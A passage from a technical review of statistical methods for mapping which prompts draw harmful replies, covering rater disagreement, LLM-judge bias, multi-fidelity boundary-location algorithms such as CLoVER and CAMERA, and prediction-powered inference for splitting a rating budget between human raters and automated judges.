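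The human labels must also be independent of the judges. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), κ between the models' predictions and the annotator's first labels was 0.59. The annotator then revised the labels after seeing the predictions, so agreement with the final labels would partly reflect the models' influence. Bavaresco (2025) compared eleven models with human annotations on 20 datasets and found that a model's reliability as a judge depends on what it is judging and on how expert the human raters are.

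### Which human label

People disagree about harm as well. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 questions about possible problems, and a single "yes" made the rating unsafe. The researchers excluded 19 raters for careless work. The other 104 gave 36,400 ratings, of which just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

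An expert in trust and safety also labelled each conversation, and five more experts verified the label. The expert's label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. The expert but not the majority considered 30% unsafe, and the majority but not the expert considered 4% unsafe. Of the 350 conversations, a map based on the expert's labels would therefore mark 91 more as unsafe than one based on the crowd's majority. Requiring less than a majority of raters to count a conversation as unsafe would bring the two maps closer, but they would still disagree on the 4%.

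When the expert and the crowd disagree about a conversation, a judge's yes-or-no verdict can match only one of them. A judge's average agreement with the two therefore can't exceed 83%, even if it matches both whenever they agree.

Averaging the ratings gives a different map from taking a majority. Suppose 40% of people would call each reply to a prompt unsafe. If f is the average rating, f is 0.4. If a majority first decides whether each reply is unsafe, f is 0. With a threshold of h = 0.3, the prompt is unsafe under the first definition and safe under the second. If the share of people who call the replies unsafe rises gradually from 40% to 60% across a group of similar prompts, the average does too, but the majority label jumps from 0 to 1. A GP with a smooth kernel would fit the average better. A developer may still prefer the majority, or an expert's ruling, if the map has to follow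 a written policy.

The criteria given to raters also move the boundary between safe and harmful responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, raters judged whether the model intended to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. The human who checked Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts looked for content that would be useful to someone trying to do harm, and by that standard the same instructions would be safe.

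### Noise or a different standard

More ratings would average out the disagreement that arises when a rater misreads a reply or clicks carelessly, because that disagreement is noise. Raters who understand a reply and still consistently disagree about whether it is acceptable have different standards, and repeated ratings only make the difference clearer. Aroyo and colleagues looked for noise by flagging people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but they acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

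Agreement among raters also varied by demographic group. By one measure, Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did. By two other measures, White raters agreed more and multiracial raters less. These measures show how uniform a group's ratings are, not how strict. The groups had only 13 to 25 members.

If groups of raters really differ in strictness, the map would depend on who is recruited. Suppose 20% of one group and 60% of another consider a reply unsafe. With equal numbers of raters from each group, 40% object. If four fifths of the raters come from the stricter group, 52% object and the majority label changes from safe to unsafe. Recruiting more raters in the same proportions wouldn't resolve this, because someone has to decide whose standard the map should reflect.

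Even with perfectly consistent raters, a small panel adds sampling noise. If 40% of a population would call a reply unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen people will call it unsafe 35% of the time. With 104 people, the chance is under 2%.

Differences in raters' strictness average out if each reply goes to new people drawn at random from the population whose standard applies. If the same three people rate the whole pool, their shared leanings become a bias. If the standard is an expert's ruling, the crowd's ratings are also biased. In DICES, a crowd majority would miss much of the region the expert rates unsafe and flag little outside it.

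## CLoVER: locating one boundary with several biased sources

TruVaR cannot correct a judge's bias. In *Contour location via entropy reduction leveraging multiple information sources*, Marques, Lam and Willcox (2018) present CLoVER, an algorithm that learns the bias of each less accurate source. They designed it for engineers who have one accurate simulation and several quick, inaccurate ones. A developer with human raters and an automated judge has much the same problem.

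### One function for the truth, another for the bias

CLoVER places one GP on the true function f and a separate one on each cheap source's bias, and it assumes that all these functions are independent. A human rating of prompt x then averages f(x), and a judge's rating averages f(x) + b(x). If k is the kernel for f and k_b the kernel for b, the covariances between the raters' average scores are

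human at x, human at x′: k(x, x′)

human at x, judge at x′: k(x, x′)

judge at x, judge at x′: k(x, x′) + k_b(x, x′)

Poloczek, Wang and Frazier had introduced this model in 2017 for optimization. The sum of two GPs is also a GP, so the usual formulas still give a prediction and a variance for f at every prompt. If n is the judge's noise variance, one judge rating at x lowers the variance of f at any prompt z by

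Cov(f(z), f(x) + b(x))² / (Var(f(x) + b(x)) + n)

For the first rating, the bias acts like extra noise, since it only makes the denominator larger. A second rating of the same prompt is less informative than it would be under TruVaR because it contains the same bias b(x) as the first.

The judge's ratings alone reveal only the sum f + b. Separating f from the bias b requires human ratings, though the kernels help because they specify how quickly each is expected to vary. If the bias changes slowly across the embedding space, a sharp rise in the judge's scores must come from f, and a few human ratings can correct the scores across a whole region. But if the bias changes as quickly as f, the judge's scores can't show whether a rise comes from f or from the bias.

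### Contour entropy

To choose the next reading, CLoVER needs a measure of how uncertain the boundary is. For each point, it takes the probabilities that f lies below a band around the threshold, inside the band or above it, and computes their entropy:

H = −p_below log p_below − p_inside log p_inside − p_above log p_above

H is zero if one outcome is certain and about 1.10 if all three are equally likely. Marques and colleagues call the average of H over the domain the contour entropy. For prompts, one would average over the pool.

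In CLoVER, the band extends two standard deviations to each side of the threshold h, so it narrows as readings accumulate. As a result, a prompt whose prediction is exactly h has an entropy of only 0.22, because f is probably inside the band, while a prompt whose prediction is two standard deviations from h has an entropy of 0.69. In a finite pool, a prompt with f = h would therefore keep some entropy however many ratings it got. A band of fixed width, matching the error a developer can tolerate, would avoid this.

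For each pair of point and source, CLoVER calculates how much one reading would reduce the contour entropy, on average over the values the reading might take. It divides this reduction by the reading's cost and takes the reading with the highest result. Learning about a judge's bias raises this score only insofar as it reduces uncertainty about f.

Each choice took about four seconds with two variables, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of readings. The computation is easier with a finite pool of prompts. For 5,694 prompts and two raters, a developer could store all the covariances in one table of 11,388 rows and columns, about a gigabyte, and update it after each rating.

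### The test with three sources

The main test used a function of two variables and two biased versions of it. It assigned a cost of 1 to each reading of the true function, 0.01 to each reading of the first biased version and 0.001 to each reading of the second. CLoVER began by reading all three at the same 10 random points. In the run that Marques and colleagues describe in detail, it finished with 17 readings of the true function and 68 of each biased version, at a total cost of 17.8.

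Across 100 runs with different starting points, the median cost was 18.1, compared with 38.0 when CLoVER used only the true function. Cheap readings made up about 4% of the cost in the detailed run, so the saving came from taking fewer expensive ones. These cost ratios are similar to the 500 to 1 assumed for human raters and a judge.

In other respects, the test was much more favourable to the method than harm ratings would be. The sources had no noise. Each bias was a smooth wave whose period along the first variable was 5.5 to 11 times that of the wave in the true function, so 10 paired readings revealed most of it. The biases also followed fixed formulas that didn't depend on the function's value.

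Another single-source rule in the same comparison stopped after a median of 33 readings, below the baseline of 38.0, although its estimates were less accurate on average than CLoVER's.

A second test located the point at which a chemical reactor becomes unstable as one parameter varies. The accurate simulation took 500 to 3,000 times as much computation as the simplified one. CLoVER ran both at two random points, then ran the simplified simulation 11 times before using the accurate one again. It found the transition with four accurate runs in all. *mfEGRA* (2019), which presents a later method of the same kind, lists CLoVER among the few methods that use several sources to locate a failure boundary.

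### The procedure with a judge and people

With prompts, the algorithm would run as follows:

1. Pick a few dozen prompts from across the pool, sample a reply to each, and have both the judge and a person rate it.
2. Fit the kernel for f to the human ratings, and the kernel for b to the differences between the judge's rating and the human's.
3. For every prompt and each rater, calculate the expected fall in contour entropy per dollar, and buy the rating with the highest score.
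4. Update the predictions for f and b. After each human rating, have the judge rate the same reply, and refit the kernels.
5. When the money runs out, label a prompt unsafe if the lower bound on f is above h and safe if the upper bound is below it. Leave the rest undecided.

The last step uses the labels from the 2013 level set algorithm, since CLoVER itself returns only the line where the predicted f crosses the threshold. The bounds must be for f, which is on the human raters' scale, not for the judge's scores.

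CLoVER treats errors as independent because two simulations have nothing in common except their input. The two ratings in a pair also share r, the chance variation in the reply, so their errors are correlated. Adding a third random term, shared by all ratings of the same reply, would account for this, and the model would still be a GP.

### What the judge can settle alone

In this invented example, the threshold and the prior mean are 0, the prior variance of f is 1, and the judge has a noise variance of 0.5 and a bias variance of 0.25. Neighbouring prompts give no information. After m judge ratings of one prompt, the variance of f is

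(0.25 + 0.5/m) / (1.25 + 0.5/m)

As m grows, this approaches 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, the same variance that one human rating with a noise variance of 0.25 would give. The table shows the bounds, three standard deviations on each side of the prediction, for a GP that allows for the bias and for one that doesn't.

| Judge ratings of one prompt | Bounds, bias included | Bounds, bias ignored |
|---|---|---|
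| 1 | ±1.96 | ±1.73 |
| 10 | ±1.44 | ±0.65 |
| 100 | ±1.35 | ±0.21 |
| Unlimited | ±1.34 | ±0 |

Suppose a prompt's true value is +0.2, which makes it unsafe, and the judge's bias there is −0.5, so the judge's ratings average −0.3. After 100 ratings, the GP that ignores the bias puts f between −0.51 and −0.09 and wrongly classifies the prompt as safe. It could have made this error after about 51 ratings, for 51 cents. The GP that includes the bias puts f between −1.59 and 1.11 and leaves the prompt undecided.

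If the whole pool follows these assumptions, unlimited judge ratings put about 15% of prompts on the wrong side of the threshold, and a GP that ignores the bias has no uncertainty about any of them. Including the bias prevents this false confidence but leaves many more prompts for human raters. With a multiplier of 3, judge ratings alone can confidently classify only 13% of the pool. That share rises to 77% with a prior mean of −2 instead of 0, which puts most prompts far from the threshold, as they should be for a safety-trained model.

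The bias term can also make human ratings worth buying. In the earlier example, where judge ratings cost $0.01, human ratings cost $5 and the human noise variance was 0.1, TruVaR never bought a human rating. The comparison here uses the variance of f removed per dollar, which is simpler to calculate than contour entropy. With the bias included, the judge is the better buy for the first 33 ratings of a prompt, and the human is better after that, because each further judge rating mostly measures the same bias again.

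Human ratings are still expensive for prompts close to the threshold. If the human ratings of the prompt at +0.2 average exactly +0.2, bringing the lower bound above zero takes 25 ratings, or $125. Without the judge's misleading ratings, it would take 23.

### What a few dozen pairs can teach

If the judge's bias is the same constant for every prompt, each pair gives a direct measurement of it. The difference between the two ratings has a noise variance of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so after 30 pairs the variance of the bias falls from 0.25 to

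1 / (1/0.25 + 30/0.6) ≈ 0.019

The 30 pairs cost about $150 and improve the judge's ratings everywhere. With unlimited judge ratings, the bounds on any prompt narrow from ±1.34 to ±0.40.

Most of that 0.6 comes from the judge's noise. Having the judge rate each paired reply 50 times costs $15 more and reduces the noise variance of the difference to 0.11 and the variance of the bias to 0.0036. The bounds then shrink to ±0.18. Repeated ratings reduce only errors that vary between runs.

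A bias that varies from prompt to prompt is much harder to learn. Suppose the biases at a prompt and its paraphrase have a correlation of 0.8. Even if human raters establish the bias exactly at the first prompt, unlimited judge ratings of the paraphrase leave bounds of ±0.86. At a correlation of 0.5, they leave bounds of ±1.19, hardly better than with no pairs. If the bias is unrelated from one prompt to the next, the GP can learn the bias only at the prompts in the pairs, so 30 pairs cover only 30 prompts.

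People must then rate replies all along the boundary. If the boundary runs through 100 groups of prompts, each with its own constant bias, 30 pairs per group would cost about $15,000. Having one person rate a reply to each of 5,694 prompts would cost about $28,000.

The algorithm also has to determine which of these situations applies. If the biases of paraphrases have a correlation of 0.8, the measured differences have a correlation of only 0.2/0.85, or about 0.24, because noise hides most of the correlation. Detecting that correlation at two standard errors above zero would take about 73 pairs of paraphrases, or 146 human ratings. If the judge rates each reply many times, about 13 pairs are enough.

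With fewer pairs, the kernel depends mostly on prior guesses. Marques and colleagues found that fitting the kernels without such guesses was sensitive to the random starting points and usually needed more data. In the reactor test, which began with two pairs, they set the expected length scales by hand because the standard recommendation suited only very smooth functions. An engineer may have a good idea of how quickly a simulation's error changes, but there is little basis for guessing how quickly a judge's bias changes across an embedding space.

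An embedding of the prompt may not be the right space for learning the judge's bias. Maia Polo and colleagues could have used text embeddings in their formula for the judge's departures from human ratings, but saw no clear advantage. Their features describe the reply instead. Compared with people, all six judges scored longer replies lower relative to other replies. On a general chat dataset, the gaps between judges and people were significant for non-technical questions but not for technical ones, though the smaller samples may partly explain that.

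*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a correction for judges that compare two answers, and proves that the correction limits bias for every group whose errors the available representation captures. A prompt embedding can capture a judge's leniency on a topic, but it can capture a bias against long replies only if some prompts tend to draw longer replies than others.

### When the bias depends on the harm

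CLoVER assumes that the bias is independent of f, which can't be true of a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. With a false-alarm rate of a and a miss rate of m, its bias is

b(x) = a − (a + m) f(x)

so it overrates safe prompts and underrates dangerous ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes judges by these two rates and calls a human-labelled calibration set essential for correcting them.

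Judges that give graded scores often have a similar problem. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge configurations with workers' ratings of AI replies to workplace tasks. Workers rated 61.1% of the replies acceptable, while the judges rated between 3.0% and 97.9% acceptable. The configuration with the average score closest to the workers' was 0.12 points too high on a nine-point scale, but it accepted 17.3 percentage points more replies than they did. Its scores were more tightly bunched than theirs, with many near the threshold. Subtracting a constant from such a judge's scores wouldn't put the boundary in the right place.

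In the invented example, suppose the judge's average is exactly half of f. The bias is then −0.5f, with a variance of 0.25 as before. Anyone who knew this could double the judge's average to recover f. CLoVER would instead multiply the average by 0.8 and report a remaining variance of 0.2. With the threshold at zero, the prediction is still on the right side. If the threshold were 1, a prompt with f = 2 would get a prediction of 0.8, which is on the wrong side.

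A natural fix is to model the judge's average as a multiple of f plus an independent bias, and to estimate the multiple from the paired ratings. Maia Polo and colleagues' formula has this form. With only 20 to 320 human labels and no features of the reply, their corrected ratings matched human ratings better than the raw ones did. Adding those features brought a smaller further improvement. A developer could therefore estimate the judge's scale first, then use paired ratings to estimate its local biases.

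Another problem is that CLoVER assumes the judges' biases are independent. Maia Polo and colleagues found that the six judges' biases overlapped considerably. If ten judges each have a bias variance of 0.25, then by CLoVER's calculation, unlimited ratings from all of them would reduce the variance of f to 0.024. But if their biases have a correlation of 0.6, as the errors of three frontier models did in Hossain and colleagues' study, those ratings can reduce it only to 0.138. Adding a bias term shared by all the judges would correct this.

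According to *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), whether a judge belongs on a panel depends on whether there are enough labels to learn what it contributes. The same test makes sense here because each judge adds another bias to fit.

CLoVER also assumes the noise variances are known. The judge's noise variance can be estimated by having it rate the same prompts repeatedly. Doing this with human raters costs more, and a wrong value for their noise variance affects everything the GP learns from the pairs. If the human noise variance is 0.4 but the GP assumes 0.1, the bias estimate from the 30 single-rated pairs has an error variance of about 0.027, while the GP calculates 0.019.

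### When the cheap source is no help

A cheap source can worsen results even if the model includes its bias. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, searched for the maximum of a six-variable function using a second source that cost a fifth as much. The search was faster than with the true function alone when the second source was a biased version of that function, but it never did as well when the second source was an unrelated function. Mikkola and colleagues suspect that the algorithm spent too much of its budget learning that the two were unrelated.

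They got similar results with the model that CLoVER uses. They also point out that its inventors tested it with a wave-shaped error 200 times smaller than the function's average value, a much easier test than most judges would provide.

As a safeguard, the algorithm runs a second search alongside the first that considers only the true source. It takes the true reading that this second search selects, unless the combined model can already predict that reading accurately and the first search has found a reading that is informative enough for its cost. In that case, it follows the first search.

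They prove that a search with this safeguard does almost as well as one that uses only the true source, although the bound grows so fast that it is useful only for the first few steps. For a map, one could fit a second GP to human ratings alone and use it to choose the next prompt for a person to rate. The judge could replace that person only where the combined GP's uncertainty is already fairly low. Nobody appears to have tested this on boundaries, but it would limit the damage from a judge that performs no better than chance on some part of the pool.

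### CAMERA: the source as an input

Renganathan, Rao and Navon (2022), in *CAMERA*, drop the separate bias functions. Each source gets a number s between 0 and 1, with 1 for the true one, and a single GP takes both x and s as inputs. The covariance between two readings is the product of a kernel for the points and a kernel for the sources:

k(x, x′) × k_s(s, s′)

This handles sources that come in a continuous range, such as a simulation that one can stop after any number of steps. CLoVER would need a separate bias function for each setting.

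Under CAMERA's product kernel, the difference between the judge and the humans has the same kernel as f, up to a constant factor, so the bias must change across the pool as quickly as the harm does. CLoVER can learn that a judge is slightly too lenient over a wide region, and then needs few pairs there, but CAMERA can't. However, CAMERA doesn't assume that the bias is independent of f. If the correlation between judge and human is 0.8, it predicts that the judge's average rises by 0.8 for each unit of f, which allows for some compression of the scale.

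CAMERA chooses the reading most likely, per unit of cost, to reveal a good place for the next true reading. Renganathan and colleagues tested it on four synthetic functions and two engineering problems. One of the functions had also been used to test CLoVER, though with a different cheap version. On that function, 100 steps of CAMERA cost 30,010, compared with 55,000 for 100 readings of the true function, and the two maps were about equally good. On a function with four separate failure boundaries, CAMERA's map was visibly better, and the saving was about the same.

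They report that CAMERA used the true source for only about a quarter of its readings, but the costs suggest a larger share. Each reading cost 550 from the true source and 50 from the cheapest, so a total of about 30,000 would pay for 50 readings from each. The 11-to-1 cost ratio is also far smaller than the ratio between human raters and an automated judge.

The most relevant result for a judge comes from a test on a turbine blade. In the simulation that took the least compute, the stress never reached the failure threshold, while the accurate simulation gave a failure probability of about 0.4%. CAMERA still did at least as well as using the accurate simulation alone for most of the budget, though its final error was slightly higher. A judge that never scores a reply above h could be useful in the same way if its scores track the human ones.

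CAMERA assumes noise-free readings, so it needs more adaptation for human raters than CLoVER does. CAMERA's proof that the predicted boundary converges on the true one relies on never taking the same reading twice, but raters are noisy, so a prompt has to be rated more than once. The proof also assumes unlimited readings, so it gives no guidance for a fixed budget.

To learn the biases, CLoVER needs readings from all the sources at the same points, whereas a model with a joint kernel can start without them. Renganathan and colleagues object that these points must form a regular grid, but Marques and colleagues used random points.

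### A judge that improves with use

In all these methods, a cheap source's bias stays the same while the algorithm learns about it. Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Bias*, study a cheap source that becomes more accurate with use. Their problem is a bandit with a few options and no boundary to locate, but they test their method, TACC, with an LLM judge.

TACC starts from a known limit B(n) on how far the average of the first n cheap ratings can be from the truth, and adds it to the usual sampling error when computing confidence bounds. Once the sampling error is small, TACC checks whether a limited number of further cheap ratings would usefully reduce B(n) and collects them if so, whereas most methods would switch to the accurate source at this point. These extra ratings together never cost more than one accurate rating.

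The main experiment compared four simple methods for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The accurate source, which compared the answer with a reference label, cost 500 per rating, and the judge cost 1. The experiment measured performance by regret, which is the sum over all ratings of each rating's cost multiplied by how much worse the chosen method was than the best.

| Method | Average regret over 200 runs |
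|---|---|
| TACC | 4,023 |
| The same method without the extra cheap ratings | 5,201 |
| A standard two-source rule with a fixed bias limit | 5,359 |
| Accurate source only | 5,083 |

Lu and colleagues also compare matched runs, where TACC's lead over the other three methods is only about half as large. In both comparisons, they simulated the judge's improvement by shrinking its bias according to a set formula towards a permanent error of 0.05. They also gave TACC a valid bound on that bias in advance, which nobody has for a real judge of harm.

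They then replaced the formula with a small judge trained on between 32 and 2,048 examples. TACC still did better than using only the accurate source, but its lead over the two other mixed methods could have been due to chance. Using only the small judge did better than TACC. The judge's average gap from the truth fell from 0.18 to 0.04 by 256 examples and showed little steady improvement after that, so the accurate source had little left to correct.

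The cost model doesn't carry over well to harm ratings. In TACC, the judge improves as the algorithm queries it, at a price of 1 per query, but a real judge has to be trained on labelled examples to improve. At $5 each, 256 human labels would cost $1,280. Training would also change the judge's ratings of every prompt at once, but TACC assumes that each option's ratings improve separately, a limitation that Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

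CLoVER gets a similar benefit from human labels without retraining the judge, because each pair improves its correction to the judge's scores. If a developer retrains the judge, or its provider updates it, the old pairs describe the bias of a model no longer in use. CLoVER can treat the new version as another source, but it needs the new judge's ratings of the paired replies to learn the new bias. The human labels remain valid, so if the developer has kept the replies, having the new judge rate 30 of them costs 30 cents.

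## Dividing a rating budget between judges and humans

CLoVER corrects a judge prompt by prompt, which can take many paired ratings. Estimating one number for a whole pool, such as the share of a model's replies that are harmful, is much easier because only the judge's average error matters. Most research on splitting a rating budget between judges and people addresses this easier problem. It shows how much human rating a judge can replace, and its random sampling methods can also be used to check a finished map.

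### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the judge rates a large number of replies, and a smaller set of paired ratings corrects its average. If J is the judge's rating of a reply and H is a human's, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ J + (1/n) Σ (H − J)

The first sum runs over N replies rated only by the judge, and the second over n replies rated by both the judge and humans. The second term measures how far the judge's average rating is from the human average. If both sets are random samples from the same pool, the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

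In this invented example, the judge flags 10% of 10,000 replies. People rate another 200 and find 14 harmful (7%), while the judge flags 24 of the same 200 (12%). The correction is 7 − 12 = −5 points, so the PPI estimate is 10 − 5 = 5%. The human ratings alone give 7%, but the judge flags a larger share of the 200 than of the 10,000, which suggests that the 200 replies were somewhat worse than usual.

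Suppose that 12 of the judge's 24 flags were right, so it raised 12 false alarms and missed two harmful replies. The standard error of the PPI estimate is then 1.86 percentage points, slightly worse than the 1.80 points for the human ratings alone. The remedy is to average the two estimates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give the best weight for the PPI estimate as

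λ = Cov(H, J) / ((1 + n/N) Var(J))

Here λ is 0.48, which gives an estimate of 6.0% with a standard error of 1.42 points. Reaching that standard error with human ratings alone would take 322 ratings. About $100 of judge ratings, at a cent each, therefore replace 122 human ratings, which would cost $610 at $5 each.

### Which replies go to a person

The PPI formula takes the number of human ratings as given. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein et al., 2025) works out how many to buy and for which replies. The judge rates every reply, and a person also rates each one with probability π. A reply contributes J to the average if only the judge rates it, and J + (H − J)/π if a person does too. Dividing by π means that a correction with a one-in-ten chance of being observed counts ten times, so the estimate stays unbiased even if people rate some kinds of reply far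 more often than others.

If π is the same for every reply, its best value is

π = √( (c_J / c_H) × E[(H − J)²] / (Var(H) − E[(H − J)²]) )

where c_J and c_H are the prices of a judge's rating and a human's. When the judge's mean squared error is close to the variance of the human ratings, or above it, the judge is no help and all the money should go to people.

The judge in the example fails this test because it was wrong on 14 of 200 replies, a mean squared error of 0.070, which exceeds the human ratings' variance of 0.065. Its raw verdicts are too confident, since only half of the replies it flags are harmful. Replacing each verdict with the share of harmful replies in its group, 0.5 for flagged replies and 0.011 for the rest, lowers the error to 0.040. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrate the judge's scores in a similar way. If a human rating costs $5 and a judge's verdict costs one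 cent, people would then rate about one reply in 18, and the same accuracy would cost 34% less than with human ratings alone.

A further saving is possible if one can tell where the judge is likely to be wrong. Let u(x) be the judge's expected squared error on replies like x. The best probability is then

π(x) = γ √u(x)

with a cap at 1, so a reply with four times the expected squared error goes to a person twice as often. If no reply reaches the cap, γ² is c_J / c_H divided by Var(H) − E[u]. Otherwise, a numerical search finds the level of error above which every reply should go to a person.

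Suppose that 80% of the replies are plain refusals with u = 0.01 and 20% are borderline with u = 0.16, so the average u is still 0.04. People now rate 2.8% of the refusals and 11% of the borderline replies, and the total cost is 57% lower than with human ratings alone, instead of 34% lower.

The saving is therefore largest when the judge's error is small, human ratings vary a lot, and the judge's errors are concentrated in identifiable replies. These conditions are hard to meet together with yes-or-no ratings, because human ratings vary little if the model is almost always safe, and an accurate judge makes few errors to concentrate. In the best case, one would know exactly which verdicts are wrong and send only those to people. With a judge that errs on 7% of replies, that would cost about 7% as much as having people rate everything.

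### What the experiments found

In the main test of cost-optimal rating, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They used the majority verdict of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash readings in place of human raters, and trained a small Gemma model to predict those verdicts and serve as the judge. They set the rule's parameters using comparisons between other models. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, the method needed about 40% of the budget that the Gemini verdicts alone would need.

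They also built an artificial version of the test from only the quarter of questions on which Gemma was most certain and the quarter on which it was least certain. They report that choosing replies by expected error helped most on this version, as the theory predicts, although the budget needed for the same accuracy was about 50%.

Three other tests used human labels. In each, the strong rater labelled the first 200 items to set the parameters. One test estimated the accuracy of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, with the classifier's own confidence as the cheap rating. A fixed rate and choosing items by expected error both did much better than human labels alone, but neither clearly beat the other. Another test measured whether a system's answers to questions were correct and supported by the document it cited. Choosing items by expected error did only slightly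 better there than a fixed rate. The last test measured whether summaries in several languages were faithful to their sources. The judge was so poor that even perfect knowledge of its errors brought only a small gain. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that a fixed rate always brought a substantial improvement, which seems too strong given the small gain on summaries.

The estimate of u(x) came from the judge's own confidence, and on several datasets the true errors would have allowed much larger savings. Overconfidence is also risky. If the judge is so sure of a reply that u(x) is estimated at 0.0001, people in the example above would review about one in 350 such replies. If they find a harmful one that the judge missed, that correction counts about 350 times and the final estimate jumps. The final estimate is still right on average, but any single result may be far off. A developer should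 therefore set a minimum chance of human review for every reply.

Kim's calculations suggest that the gain from having people rate a larger share of the items where the judge predicts human ratings less well is usually modest. In one example, the judge's ratings explain 80% of the variance in human ratings for one half of the items and 30% for the other. The cheapest plan has people rate 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second. Across the cases Kim compares, varying the share in this way saves at most 12.9% of the human ratings, and barely 2% if the judge explains 60% of the variance in one group and 30% in the other.

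### The factor-of-two limit

However many judge ratings one buys, they can't replace all the human ones. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's, the judge can increase the effective number of human ratings by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

For yes-or-no ratings, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that samples at random and ignores the prompts' content can do better than the weighted form of PPI. Kim expresses the same limit as a sample size. If ρ² is 0.7, a study that would need 200 human ratings without a judge still needs at least 60, and with 2,000 judge ratings it needs 65. ρ² has to be estimated in a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will have too few human ratings.

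Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² is at most 0.5, and the factor at most 2, if

0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b

Here, agreement is the share of replies on which the judge matches people, and b is the model's true score, which in a safety test is the share of safe replies. The limit therefore applies if the judge is wrong at least as often as the model gives harmful replies. In the example, the judge was wrong on 7% of replies and 7% were harmful, so the limit applies. The actual factor was 1.6.

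The proof shows that a judge comes closest to a factor of 2 when harmful replies are very rare and it catches all of them but raises one false alarm for each. Half of its flags are then wrong, and only a human rater can tell which.

This condition is easy to meet when testing a safe model. If 0.5% of replies are harmful, a judge that agrees with people 99% of the time makes twice as many mistakes as there are harmful replies, so it can save at most half the human ratings. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, the judge flagged about 7.5% of Qwen's replies but disagreed with the human rater on 20% of a sample. If the disagreement was similar across all the replies, the study would meet the condition by a wide margin, and the same limit would apply.

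High agreement between the judge and human raters doesn't guarantee even a small saving. Suppose 5% of replies are harmful and the judge flags 5% at random. Its ratings match the human ratings 90.5% of the time and have no average bias, but they carry no information about which replies are harmful.

Dorner and colleagues found factors below 2 in nearly all their tests, which used multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbot answers. The clear exceptions came when the strongest models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The judges are now old, but the theorem depends only on how a judge's mistakes compare with those of the model it judges, not on how capable the judge is.

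There are several ways around the limit:

- **A better judge.** If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor is 2/ε. A judge with half as many mistakes could therefore stretch human ratings up to four times as far.
- **A pool where harm is common.** If half the replies are harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time, the condition fails. The actual factor may still be small, however. It is 1.56 if the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless replies.
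- **Selective sampling.** The theorem assumes that the replies for human rating are a random sample. Splitting a multiple-choice test into its 57 subjects raised the factor above 2 in only six subjects with one judge and one with another.
- **Accepting some bias.** The theorem covers only unbiased estimates.

### Bounds on a judge's error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) take the last of these approaches in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They estimate the harmful share θ together with the judge's two error rates, restricting those rates to ranges that are plausible given the paired ratings. In the invented example, the judge caught 12 of 14 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 12 of 186 harmless ones. By default, the method would limit the catch rate to about 70–92% and the false-alarm rate to about 5–9%.

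The judge's other ratings then help to estimate θ, because the share of replies that the judge flags depends on θ and the two error rates, by the same formula as its average verdict on a single prompt. If the judge flags 10% of replies and catches 85% of harmful ones, a false-alarm rate of 5% implies θ = 6.3%, while a rate of 9% implies θ = 1.3%. The catch rate matters much less: with a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, raising the catch rate from 70% to 92% lowers the implied θ only from 5.5% to 4.1%. Shen and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate generally matters more when failures are rare, so human ratings of harmless replies are valuable because they help to estimate that rate.

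On PKU-SafeRLHF, the method's mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. Estimating separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence brought the reduction to more than 30% when human labels were scarce, about the same improvement as collecting 40% more human ratings. The ranges come from the same labels that the method then uses to estimate θ, and the theory doesn't cover using the labels twice.

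### Several judges

With more than one judge, dividing the budget also means choosing which judge to use. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims for an accurate score for every reply rather than an accurate average, and shows that each reply needs only one judge, the one with the lowest product of price and noise variance. TruVaR uses the same product to choose between raters once little uncertainty remains.

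Suppose that judge A costs one cent per rating and judge B costs five. The better judge for a given reply is the one with the lower product of cost and noise variance. On a borderline reply, A's noise variance is 0.5 and B's is 0.05, so B is better. On a plain refusal, both have a variance of 0.02, so A is better. To minimise the total squared error over all the replies, the money spent on each reply should be proportional to the square root of this product for the judge chosen.

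Since the variances are unknown, the algorithm first has every judge rate every reply several times. It adds a safety margin to each estimated variance, so that a few identical ratings don't make a judge look perfectly consistent. Lee and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, the algorithm does nearly as well as it would if the variances were known in advance. In tests with three judges and real ratings, it did better than splitting the budget equally.

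The method's weakness is that it assumes all the judges are unbiased. On the real ratings, the error seemed to level off above zero as the budget grew, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges' averages may differ from the consensus scores they used as the truth. Their method also estimates each prompt separately, without using ratings of neighbouring prompts, so a map made with it would lose the main advantage of a GP.

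*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines several cheap sources with accurate measurements that can correct their bias. It divides the budget according to the prices and the estimated correlations between sources. It had lower error than existing methods in three kinds of language model evaluation, but it too is designed for overall estimates rather than a label for each prompt.

### Why human sampling must continue

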